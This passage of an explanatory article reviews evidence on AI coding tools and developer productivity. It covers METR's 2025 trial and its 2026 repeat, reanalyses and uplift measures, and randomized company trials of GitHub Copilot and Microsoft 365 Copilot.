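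The share of time with no activity on screen also rose. In *Not So Fast*, Newman (2025) suggests that waiting for the AI may have broken developers' concentration. Newman adjusts for the longer total times with AI and concludes that developers saved some time on research and coding but lost more to prompting, waiting and reviewing.

The recordings can't fully explain the 19% slowdown, though. The labellers started with the shorter videos, partly to save money, so the sample leaves out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

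### The 21 possible explanations

Becker and colleagues listed 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown, including flaws in their experiment. They checked each one using surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Assessment | Factors |
|---|---|
| Evidence that it contributed (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
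| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unusual tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first versions of the code; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for AI; not getting the best out of the models |
| Evidence against (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

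Over-optimism matters because nobody had to use AI. Developers who cared only about speed and knew that AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it, so the worst result would have been no change. People are more likely to keep using a tool that slows them down if they believe it helps.

AI had less to contribute because the developers already knew their projects well. During the second half of the trial, they rated in advance how well they knew each kind of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on those that required little documentation. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, thought an agent had no chance of doing better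 than they could there.

The projects were also hard for the AI to work on. They were very large and about ten years old on average. Developers complained that the AI changed unrelated parts of a project, and that they had to find and undo these changes.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they needed to modify AI-written code, 75% read every line of it, and 56% often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the code away and solved it by hand. Developers spend time requesting, reading and testing suggestions that they end up rejecting, so a tool can slow them down even if some of its suggestions are excellent.

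Finally, experienced contributors rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer knew that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The AI had no access to this information, and explaining it all in a prompt would have been very hard.

These five factors overlap, since an old and complicated project tends to have more unwritten rules, and AI output that breaks them is less reliable. The trial also cannot measure how much each factor contributed. The researchers warn that it had too few tasks for firm conclusions about subgroups, and they describe this part of their analysis as speculative.

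### Statistical objections

The trial had only 16 participants, but it randomized tasks rather than people. This gave it 246 observations, which is enough to detect a moderate effect. By the researchers' estimates, AI slowed down about three-quarters of the developers, so the average doesn't depend on one or two people.

The interval of 2% to 39% mainly reflects uncertainty from chance differences between tasks, but a different group of 16 developers might also have had a different average effect. When Becker and colleagues repeatedly resampled developers as well as tasks, they got a somewhat wider interval. The original interval's lower end is only two points above zero, so a slightly wider one could include zero.

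The estimated slowdown also depends on how missing correction times are handled. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so the researchers filled in the average correction time. When they instead assumed an extra hour of corrections for the unreviewed tasks without AI, and none for those with it, the estimated slowdown fell to 14%. The opposite assumption raised it to 23%. Both assumptions are extreme, since corrections took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 minutes without.

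Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that the experiment can't support precise error bars. The usual calculation assumes that the time a task takes depends only on whether that task allowed AI, not on what happened with the others. But developers chose the order themselves after learning which tasks allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. They might have done the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, or learned something on one task that helped with the next. Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same percentage effect for everyone.

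The researchers heard no reports of developers choosing the order that way but say they can't rule it out. It would produce a false slowdown only if developers tended to do the AI tasks at worse moments. An arbitrary order would mostly add noise. Recht also suggests that people get faster with a new tool after using it several times. The researchers checked for this by leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did, and found a similar slowdown.

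Recht would prefer to report only the averages and the spread of times in the two groups of tasks. That would have made AI look worse, because the raw gap was 34%. Recht also objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, since the same 16 people worked under both conditions and there was no separate control group. However, the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random. Recht still accepts that people are far too optimistic about the productivity gains from coding tools.

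Recht had asked METR to publish the data, which are now public. Reinhart (2025) uses them in a statistics exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, and suggests a model in which each developer has their own typical speed and perhaps their own AI effect. When Becker and colleagues allowed for differences in typical speed in one of their checks, the result barely changed.

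*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, estimates what the average effect would be across many similar trials with different developers and projects. Under five sets of assumptions, the probability that AI slows people down on average was between 66% and 79%. If such trials vary as much as a collection of economics experiments does, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

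A single trial cannot show how much results vary between trials, so the width of that range comes almost entirely from the assumptions borrowed from other fields. For METR's own trial, the reanalysis gives nearly the same estimate and interval as the original analysis. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

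### Objections about the developers and their work

Another common complaint is that the developers were new to Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used chatbots or similar AI tools. But developers with previous Cursor experience were slowed by a similar amount to those without it, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. According to AI Engineer, Becker watched many of the recordings and found the prompting generally reasonable, and sometimes better than Becker's own.

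At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and AI seemed to speed that person up by roughly 25%. After the paper came out, a second developer corrected their self-reported experience to over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks would bring the estimated speedup for users with more than 50 hours to about zero. Hardly anyone in the trial had months of daily practice, so it can't establish how that much practice would change the effect.

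Some developers also switched to Cursor from an editor they knew well, which alone might have slowed them. But those who used comparable editors with and without AI had a slowdown of 24%.

Self-reported working times could be biased, for instance if people remember tasks without AI as shorter than they were. On tasks where the researchers could check, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own reports. But recordings can't show whether developers worked equally hard with and without AI. Developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry while a prompt was running. The researchers decided against bonuses for finished tasks because bonuses might have led developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

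In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, participant Ruben Bloom describes losing much of AI's benefit in everyday work by opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. Bloom was more careful during the trial. Such distraction may be a real drawback of using slow AI tools, in which case the measured effect should include it.

Cheating and lack of use can't easily explain the result. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden, and they didn't use it in about 16% of those where it was allowed. As Newman points out, both would hide an effect rather than create a slowdown. (Newman is not a fully independent reviewer, since Becker and colleagues thank Newman for feedback on the project.)

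Overuse could explain part of the slowdown. The instructions were to use AI as much or as little as seemed helpful, but several developers said that being in an experiment had led them to use it unproductively. By Newman's count, developers who described their AI use as normal did 70 of the tasks, those who were experimenting with AI did 119, and those who used it as much as possible did 57. The normal users had a smaller slowdown, though AI still didn't speed them up. The difference between the groups was too uncertain for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

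People might also do more with AI than the task required, such as handling rare cases or writing extra tests, and so take longer but produce something better. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and AI may write longer code for the same job. The researchers told Newman that they had read the code and noticed only slightly more tests and comments. Developers who thought AI had widened the scope of their tasks slowed down less than the others. That counts against this explanation, although this evidence relies on the developers' own impressions.

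Unfinished tasks are another possible source of bias, because developers might have avoided hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. Developers left 13 tasks unfinished, 7 without AI and 6 with it. Among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard. The researchers reviewed these and found no sign that developers dropped them because AI was allowed or forbidden.

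The selection of people and tasks is harder to check. Someone who depends on AI may refuse to join a trial that forbids it half the time. The researchers heard no such objections while recruiting, but one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join again for this reason. METR (2026) reports that such refusals became a serious problem in its later trial. Developers also said the tasks were shorter than their usual ones, and the trial left out code review and design discussions. We can't tell which way these differences in tasks affect the result, since short, clearly defined tasks are easier both for AI and for an expert working alone.

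### Early-2025 tools in an unusual setting

Becker and colleagues say the trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because these participants and projects weren't typical. AI might save a lot of time on a small new project or in code the developer has never seen. They also say the trial doesn't show that AI never helped these participants, or that it slows down work other than programming. METR (2025) later said it had thought hard about how to present the result, because surprising findings about AI are easy to misinterpret.

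The researchers also do not rule out that better use of the same models could have saved time, for example by having AI produce many solutions and pick the best. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects. But they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person would have had to finish the work.

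The tools have also changed considerably since the trial. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to Newman, none of the developers had adopted the new coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Within months of taking part, Bloom noticed that the models had improved a lot. Bloom found it plausible that AI had been a hindrance during the trial, but much harder to believe that it still was.

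## The repeat trial and the problem of which tasks get counted

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. By then, more open-source developers were using coding agents, which nobody in the first trial had adopted. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

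Ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and METR recruited 47 new ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, under much the same procedure as before. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Output per hour (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
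| First trial, all 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

METR writes the newer estimates as −18% and −4%, where a negative number means less time. It also calls them "speedups", and *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) notes that some posts described the −18% as an 18% productivity boost.

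Both newer intervals include zero, so neither estimate alone rules out that AI made no difference. The change from 19% more time to 18% less is harder to attribute to chance. On the logarithmic scale, the two estimates are 0.37 apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.16 if we treat the trials as independent. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. But six of the original developers are missing from the second trial and the tasks were new, so better tools are only one possible cause.

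The gap between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance, so it is no reason to think that AI helps more on old, complicated projects than on new ones.

### Why METR calls the data unreliable

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the original trial told METR they were "torn" between helping to update the data and how much they liked using AI. If the developers who refuse are those who gain most from AI, the average gain measured among the rest is too low.

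In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld may be much smaller. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks can't have been thinking only about money, because at $50 an hour, doing such a task by hand would have earned $1,000, compared with $100 for doing it in two hours with AI.

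Randomization doesn't solve these problems, because it happens after developers have decided to join and chosen which tasks to submit. It makes the tasks with and without AI similar to each other, but not to the tasks that developers didn't submit.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the comparison between submitted tasks as well. Suppose nine tasks take an hour each by hand and a tenth takes 11 hours, for an average of two hours. AI halves the time for every task, so the average with AI is one hour. If developers give up on the 11-hour task when working by hand, the average without AI also falls to one hour, and the trial shows no saving. Adjusting for developers' forecasts would correct part of this error if they had expected the task to be long.

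Agents made working time hard to define. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then check the result for 15 minutes. The task took either 25 minutes or 75, depending on whether those 50 minutes count. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI either saved 58% of the time or added 25%. METR considers this problem less serious than the selection of people and tasks, though it calls the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

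Finally, some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had used AI. Comparing completion times does not measure these differences.

METR concludes that the true saving for these developers is probably larger than its estimates. Conversations with participants also suggested that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but METR describes the trial's data as only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

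### How much withheld tasks can matter

A small example shows how strongly selection can affect the average. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. The true average saving is:

(70 × 5% + 30 × 80%) ÷ 100 = 27.5%

Now the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial includes 80 tasks, and the average saving falls by almost half:

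(70 × 5% + 10 × 80%) ÷ 80 = 14.4%

The gain in output per hour falls from 38% to 17%, even though the developer withheld only 20 of the 100 tasks and the experiment could be flawless within the remaining 80. Adding participants who all chose their tasks in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

The example assumes that the developer knows which tasks AI speeds up. In METR's first trial, developers expected AI to save time, but it slowed them down. Suppose the 20 withheld tasks only seemed ideal for AI, and the real saving on them was 5%. The true average over all 100 tasks would then be 12.5%, so the trial's 14.4% would be slightly too high. METR's view that its estimates are too low therefore depends on developers being at least roughly right about where AI helps. The first trial gives some support for this, since developers ranked their tasks fairly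 well.

### What the submitted tasks reveal

The tasks that developers did submit can show whether AI's effect varies enough for selection to matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed METR's published data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

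We would expect this if developers can partly tell which tasks suit AI. However, TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one because it gave a large difference, and the analysis doesn't include margins of error. A cut-off in minutes also favours long tasks. A predicted drop from ten hours to nine counts as a large saving, but a drop from 50 minutes to 5 doesn't.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls extreme results towards the average. The largest saving was 25%.

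To get a rough idea of what the trial had missed, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were absent and that AI helped more with these. The 7-point difference between the two kinds of task serves as the extra saving on absent tasks:

- For the average developer, half the tasks have a saving of 6% and half have 13%, which averages 9.5%.
- For developers like the one who gained most, half have 25% and half have 32%, which averages 28.5%.
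- The average of these two figures is 19%, and TFD reports 20%, presumably because of rounding.

TFD presents this as a deliberately generous guess rather than a correction. Half is a high figure for the missing share, since METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the calculation also assumes that AI helps with the missing tasks only slightly more than with the submitted ones. The developer who expected to need 2 hours instead of 20 was predicting a saving of 90%, far beyond anything in TFD's estimates. If that prediction was even half right, and such tasks are common, 20% is too low. Nobody timed those tasks, so the data can't show whether it is.

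### Three measures for one working day

Even if every developer submitted every task, the result would still depend on when they wrote the list, because of task substitution. Some of METR's participants said they had begun to take on different kinds of tasks with agents.

*Formal Uplift*, a note for METR by Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), describes three ways to measure the effect. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI raises productivity, so 1 means no change. Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical period without AI, and new tasks are those the same person chooses with AI available.

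- Uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- Uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- Uplift in value = value of the work done with AI ÷ value of the work done without it, in the same number of hours

A hypothetical worker spends four hours a day on design and four on coding. AI makes the coding five times faster and doesn't affect the design. One unit of either kind of work is the amount that takes an hour without AI, and the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of design units and coding units. Under this formula, the two kinds of work complement each other, so a lot of code is worth little without a design.

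It still makes sense for this person to spend half the day on each. Four hours of coding now produce 20 units instead of 4.

| | Design units | Coding units | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| New tasks | 4 | 20 | 24 | 8 | 8.94 |

The uplift is 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67 on old tasks, 24 ÷ 8 = 3 on new tasks, and 8.94 ÷ 4 = 2.24 in value. All three figures are for the same person using the same tool on the same day, and none contains a measurement error.

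Uplift on old tasks understates value because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that now takes less time. Uplift on new tasks overstates value because it counts 20 units of coding as worth the 20 hours they would take by hand, although this person chose to do only 4 units when coding by hand was the only option.

Cunningham and Whitfill prove that, under certain assumptions, value lies between the other two measures. With AI, the person could do 1.67 times the old mix in the same eight hours. They choose a different mix, so it must be worth at least 1.67 times as much as the old one. Without AI, they could have done a third of the new mix in eight hours. They preferred the old mix, so the new one can't be worth more than three times as much.

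### Apps that nobody would have written by hand

The gap between the measures is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have done without AI because they took too long, but now do often because AI makes them quick. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had also sped up building such apps, but not enough to make them worth the effort.

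Suppose an app would take 200 hours to build by hand and takes one hour with an agent. The uplift on this task is 200. But if its owner would have given up at most five hours to have it, the app is worth five hours of their time, and they have gained four. Uplift on new tasks like this one can exceed uplift in value by any amount.

This may help explain why people can feel several times more productive while economic statistics show little change. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls it a potentially better explanation than measurement error or the slow spread of the technology. Cunningham and Whitfill more cautiously call it a partial explanation. Cadillac tasks could account for most of the gap only if they made up much of the work people do with AI, and the argument itself doesn't show that they do.

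### The assumptions and Toby Ord's objection

The proof assumes that people divide a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce the most value. It also assumes that AI doesn't make any task slower, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

According to Windfall Trust, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticised Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that assign a value to each mix of work. The pair agreed that these were simplifications but said their main conclusion also holds under broader assumptions.

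The choice of formula can matter. If the value of a day is design times coding, without the square root, the person in the example makes the same choices, but value rises from 16 to 80, an uplift of 5, which is well outside the range from 1.67 to 3. The proof fails because doubling both design and coding now quadruples the value.

Measuring value by the time a person would need to produce it without AI avoids this problem. To match the value of the new day's work without AI, the person would need 8.94 units each of design and coding, which take 17.9 hours. Dividing by eight hours gives 2.24 again, whether or not the formula includes the square root. Cunningham and Whitfill define this alternative in their note, and it supports their reply.

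A difficulty remains when someone's priorities change as they get more done, for example because they need a certain amount of code and have little use for more. The answer can then depend on whether we ask how long it takes to match the value of the old day's work or the new day's. The lower limit is guaranteed only for the old value, and the upper limit only for the new one.

The assumption that people use their time in the best way seems more doubtful to me than the formula, given how badly developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect. Suppose the person in the example gets carried away and spends seven and a half hours on coding and half an hour on design. They produce 37.5 units of code and half a unit of design. Uplift on new tasks rises to 4.75, but the value of the day is only 8% higher than before AI, which is less than the uplift on old tasks. A manager could cause the same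 result by rewarding staff for the amount of code they write.

METR's trial doesn't closely match any of the three measures. Developers chose their tasks when AI was already part of their work, which brings the list closer to new tasks. But they left out work they would hate to do by hand, which probably includes many of the tasks they took on because of AI. Counts of what people produce after adopting an agent include all of that work, so a small gain in a trial and a large one in activity logs can both be correct.

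### Options for a new design

METR listed six ways to continue, each of which gives up something that the original design provided.

| Option | What it would improve | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals and withheld tasks | Long projects don't fit into a short trial |
| Records of real work, such as commits and conversations with agents | Nobody has to give up AI | Researchers must estimate how long the work would have taken without AI |
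| Questionnaires | They are cheap and can cover many occupations | People misjudge their own gains |
| Fixed tasks | Participants can't withhold or switch tasks | The tasks may not resemble people's jobs |
| Tests of agents working alone | They need no control group of people | They don't measure how much time a person saves |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals and less precise results |

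Higher pay is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive. If tasks took two hours on average, as in the first trial, 800 of them would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. Higher pay would also work less well as developers came to rely more on AI.

If researchers randomized developers instead of tasks, some developers would have to give up AI for the whole trial rather than for half their tasks, so those who depend on it would have even more reason to refuse. The results would also be less precise, because developers differ greatly in speed and researchers could no longer compare each person's work with and without AI. And if developers knew their group before choosing their tasks, those with AI might choose different work. Time per task would then be measured on different work in each group, so researchers would need a way to compare the value of the two groups' output.

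Fixed tasks seem the most practical option for comparing tools. METR tried a version in which nobody has to work without AI in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further.

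People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Comparing the time taken to reach the same result avoids the problem of people producing better work in the same time. Limiting active time also avoids having to decide how to count the hours when an agent works unattended.

The pilot shows how much one model improved on another, not how much AI helps compared with no AI. To estimate that, researchers could have other people do the same task with Opus 4.6 or without any AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast on that task. But the task, making a script run faster, is unusually easy to measure because anyone can time the result. The factor could be very different for work that needs a reviewer's judgement.

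METR has also begun to use other kinds of evidence, including a survey of 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI and an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, which drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improving its models on well-defined tasks had increased by a factor of about two, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models.

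This approach avoids asking anyone to work without AI, and it looks at what the work achieved instead of counting tasks. But a company's rate of progress also depends on its computers, its staff and its ideas, so estimating AI's share of it takes much more guesswork than comparing two randomly chosen groups of tasks. Outsiders can't fully check that guesswork. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

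### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Six months passed between the start of METR's second trial and the publication of its results. AI models can change a lot in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original analysis. At that rate, it would almost triple during a six-month trial and grow almost fivefold again in the nine months after METR published its results. The updated analysis from November found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

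METR's benchmark measures which test tasks models can complete, but work on an old project may also depend on unwritten knowledge. So AI doesn't necessarily save people twice as much time when the horizon doubles.

The pace of improvement is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

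Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If progress on real work is generally slower in this way, a trial on people's own tasks stays relevant for longer than the benchmark suggests.

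METR's pilot provides more direct evidence because people did the work. On its one task, replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 cut the human time needed by 45%. That is more than twice the saving METR had measured for its returning developers when it compared AI with no AI.

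## Company trials that randomized access to AI tools

METR had trouble finding developers who would give up AI for half their tasks. An employer introducing a new tool can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which staff get it first. People with access use the tool as much or as little as they like in their normal work, and the company's systems record what they produce. Nobody chooses which tasks to submit or reports their own working time. At Microsoft, most staff without access never heard from the organisers.

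Researchers give up a lot of control in these trials. Many people who are offered the tool don't use it, and some of those who were supposed to wait get it early.

### Three trials of Copilot's autocomplete

Cui and colleagues analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete. Microsoft began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and randomly gave access to about half of 1,746 developers, telling them about the tool by email. Accenture, a consulting firm, ran its trial from July to December 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It also offered a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot. In September and October 2023, an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers to use Copilot. It randomized the order of the invitations, so some teams got access up to six weeks before others.

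The researchers had data on 4,867 developers after excluding people such as those who had left or had adopted Copilot too early. Their main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week, and they treat pull requests as completed tasks.

| Company | Developers analysed | Change in completed tasks among users | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval | Weight in combined result |
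|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% | 100% |

Cui and colleagues combined the companies' estimates by weighting each one by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise estimates count for more. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight. The combined result therefore depends almost entirely on the 1,837 developers at Microsoft and Accenture, and citing the full 4,867 makes it sound more solid than it is.

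The three estimates look very different, but each has such a wide interval that the true effect could be the same at all three companies. It could also differ a lot, for example because Accenture's developers mostly change their clients' live software and each pull request therefore goes through several stages of review.

The researchers had data on commits and builds only for Microsoft and Accenture. Commits rose by 13.55% (standard error 10.0), which isn't statistically significant, and builds rose by 38.38% (standard error 12.55). More than half of the combined increase in builds comes from Accenture, where builds rose by 92% but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers there may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and running the code to see whether it worked. That would produce many builds without much finished work, which is a good reason to measure output by pull requests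 instead.

The number of pull requests can also be a misleading measure of output if they become smaller or worse. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, and no other measure of quality, such as the number of review comments, changed significantly. These measures are indirect because the researchers couldn't see the code.

Cui and colleagues also report larger gains for less experienced developers. At Microsoft, users who had been at the company for less than the median time completed 39% more tasks, compared with 13% for the others. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21).

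### From the effect of access to the effect of use

The 26% is an estimate of the effect of using Copilot, and it applies to developers who took up the tool because they were offered it. The effect of access is instead the difference in output between all developers who were offered Copilot, including those who never opened it, and those who weren't offered it.

Comparing users with non-users directly would bring back selection effects, so researchers compare the two randomized groups in full and then scale up the difference:

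effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using the tool among those offered it − share using it among the others)

Suppose 100 developers get access and 40 of them use the tool, while nobody in the control group does. If each user produces 20% more and the other 60 produce the same as before, the average gain across all 100 is 8%. A researcher who observes the 8% gain can divide it by 0.4, the share who used the tool, to recover the 20% gain among users.

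Cui and colleagues estimate the effects of both access to Copilot and use of it, for the period before the control groups got access. At Microsoft, over the first 29 weeks, access raised completed tasks by an estimated 3.9% and use raised them by an estimated 22%. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that average uptake was about 18 percentage points higher in the group with access than in the control group. At Accenture, the estimates were 9.4% for access and 18.7% for use, which implies a gap in uptake of about 50 points. Across both companies, access raised completed tasks by an estimated 4.7%, with a 95% interval from 2% fewer to 12% more.

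A company that pays for a licence for every developer, whether or not they use it, should care about the effect of access. But uptake grew a lot after these periods, so 4.7% is probably too low an estimate of the later effect of access.

The division is valid only if access affects output only through use. Accenture's training session and the managers' encouragement could have motivated people even if they never used Copilot. If that alone raised output by 2% in the example above, use would account for only 6 of the 8 points, and its effect would be 15%. Developers without access may also benefit when their colleagues finish sooner, which would make the tool look less effective than it is. Microsoft assigned access by whole team for some developers, which should reduce this problem.

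Even when the assumption holds, the result applies only to people whom the offer persuaded to use the tool. An email may mainly attract developers who expect to benefit, while pressure from a manager also brings in those who expect little benefit. Cui and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible reason the estimate is higher at Microsoft than at Accenture.

### Why thousands of developers gave an imprecise answer

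Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Uptake stayed fairly low until the company sent two reminders in February 2023, which raised it to 42.5% within two weeks.

If Copilot makes users 20% more productive, it raises the group's average output by 1.7% when 8.5% of the group uses it, and by 8.5% when 42.5% does. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a trial with the lower uptake would need 25 times as many developers to detect the same benefit with the same certainty. Dividing by uptake doesn't recover the lost precision, because it increases the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. At Microsoft, the estimated effect of access was 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points, and the estimated effect of use was 22%, with a standard error of 22 points.

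Soon after the reminders, the control group got Copilot too. By early 2023, many developers had heard about AI coding tools, and teams without Copilot began asking for it, so Microsoft ended the trial in April, earlier than planned. The gap in uptake had been wide for only a few weeks. By January 2024, 76% of the original access group and 64% of the control group had adopted Copilot, and comparing groups with such similar adoption rates provides little information about its effect.

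Cui and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to periods when the gap was wide. Without that weighting, the estimate for Microsoft falls from 27% to 11%, and the combined estimate falls from 26% to a statistically insignificant 19%, with a standard error of 15 points. The weighting is sensible if Copilot's effect stayed the same throughout. However, the researchers registered the study only after the trials, so they hadn't publicly committed to this method in advance.

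Most developers also complete no pull requests in a typical week. The share of weeks with at least one was 37% at Microsoft, 34% at the manufacturer and 13% at Accenture. Before the trial, Accenture's developers averaged about 0.13 pull requests a week, so a 26% gain would give each user one extra pull request every 30 weeks. The control group there waited only about 21 weeks for access, so the researchers were looking for less than one extra pull request per user, when a single busy week could produce several.

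Accenture abandoned an earlier trial, started in April 2023, after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Among the 204 developers who remained, the estimated effect on completed tasks was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Records of who used Copilot were incomplete, so Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%, with a standard error of 9.9 points.

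An ordinary difference-in-differences analysis of the same companies, ignoring the random assignment, estimates a gain of 6% with a standard error of 1.7 points. This is much more precise, but it may be distorted because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The experimental estimate of 26% more output, or 21% less time per task, is far below the 56% time saving in the web server experiment, but the two results can be compatible. If Copilot saves 56% of the time on work that resembles the web server and nothing on other work, developers who spend 37% of their time on such work would save 21% overall. Cui and colleagues similarly point out that coding is only part of a developer's job and that some of it suits Copilot less well.

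### Email, meetings and documents

Microsoft also sells an assistant for office work, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It can summarise email threads and draft replies in Outlook, take notes on video meetings in Teams, and draft text in Word. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the assistant with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and agreed to distribute at least 50 of them at random among staff it had enrolled in the study. The trial lasted six months at each firm.

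The researchers, three of whom worked for Microsoft, used records of when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited files. They couldn't read anyone's emails or documents. They counted someone as a regular user if that person used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

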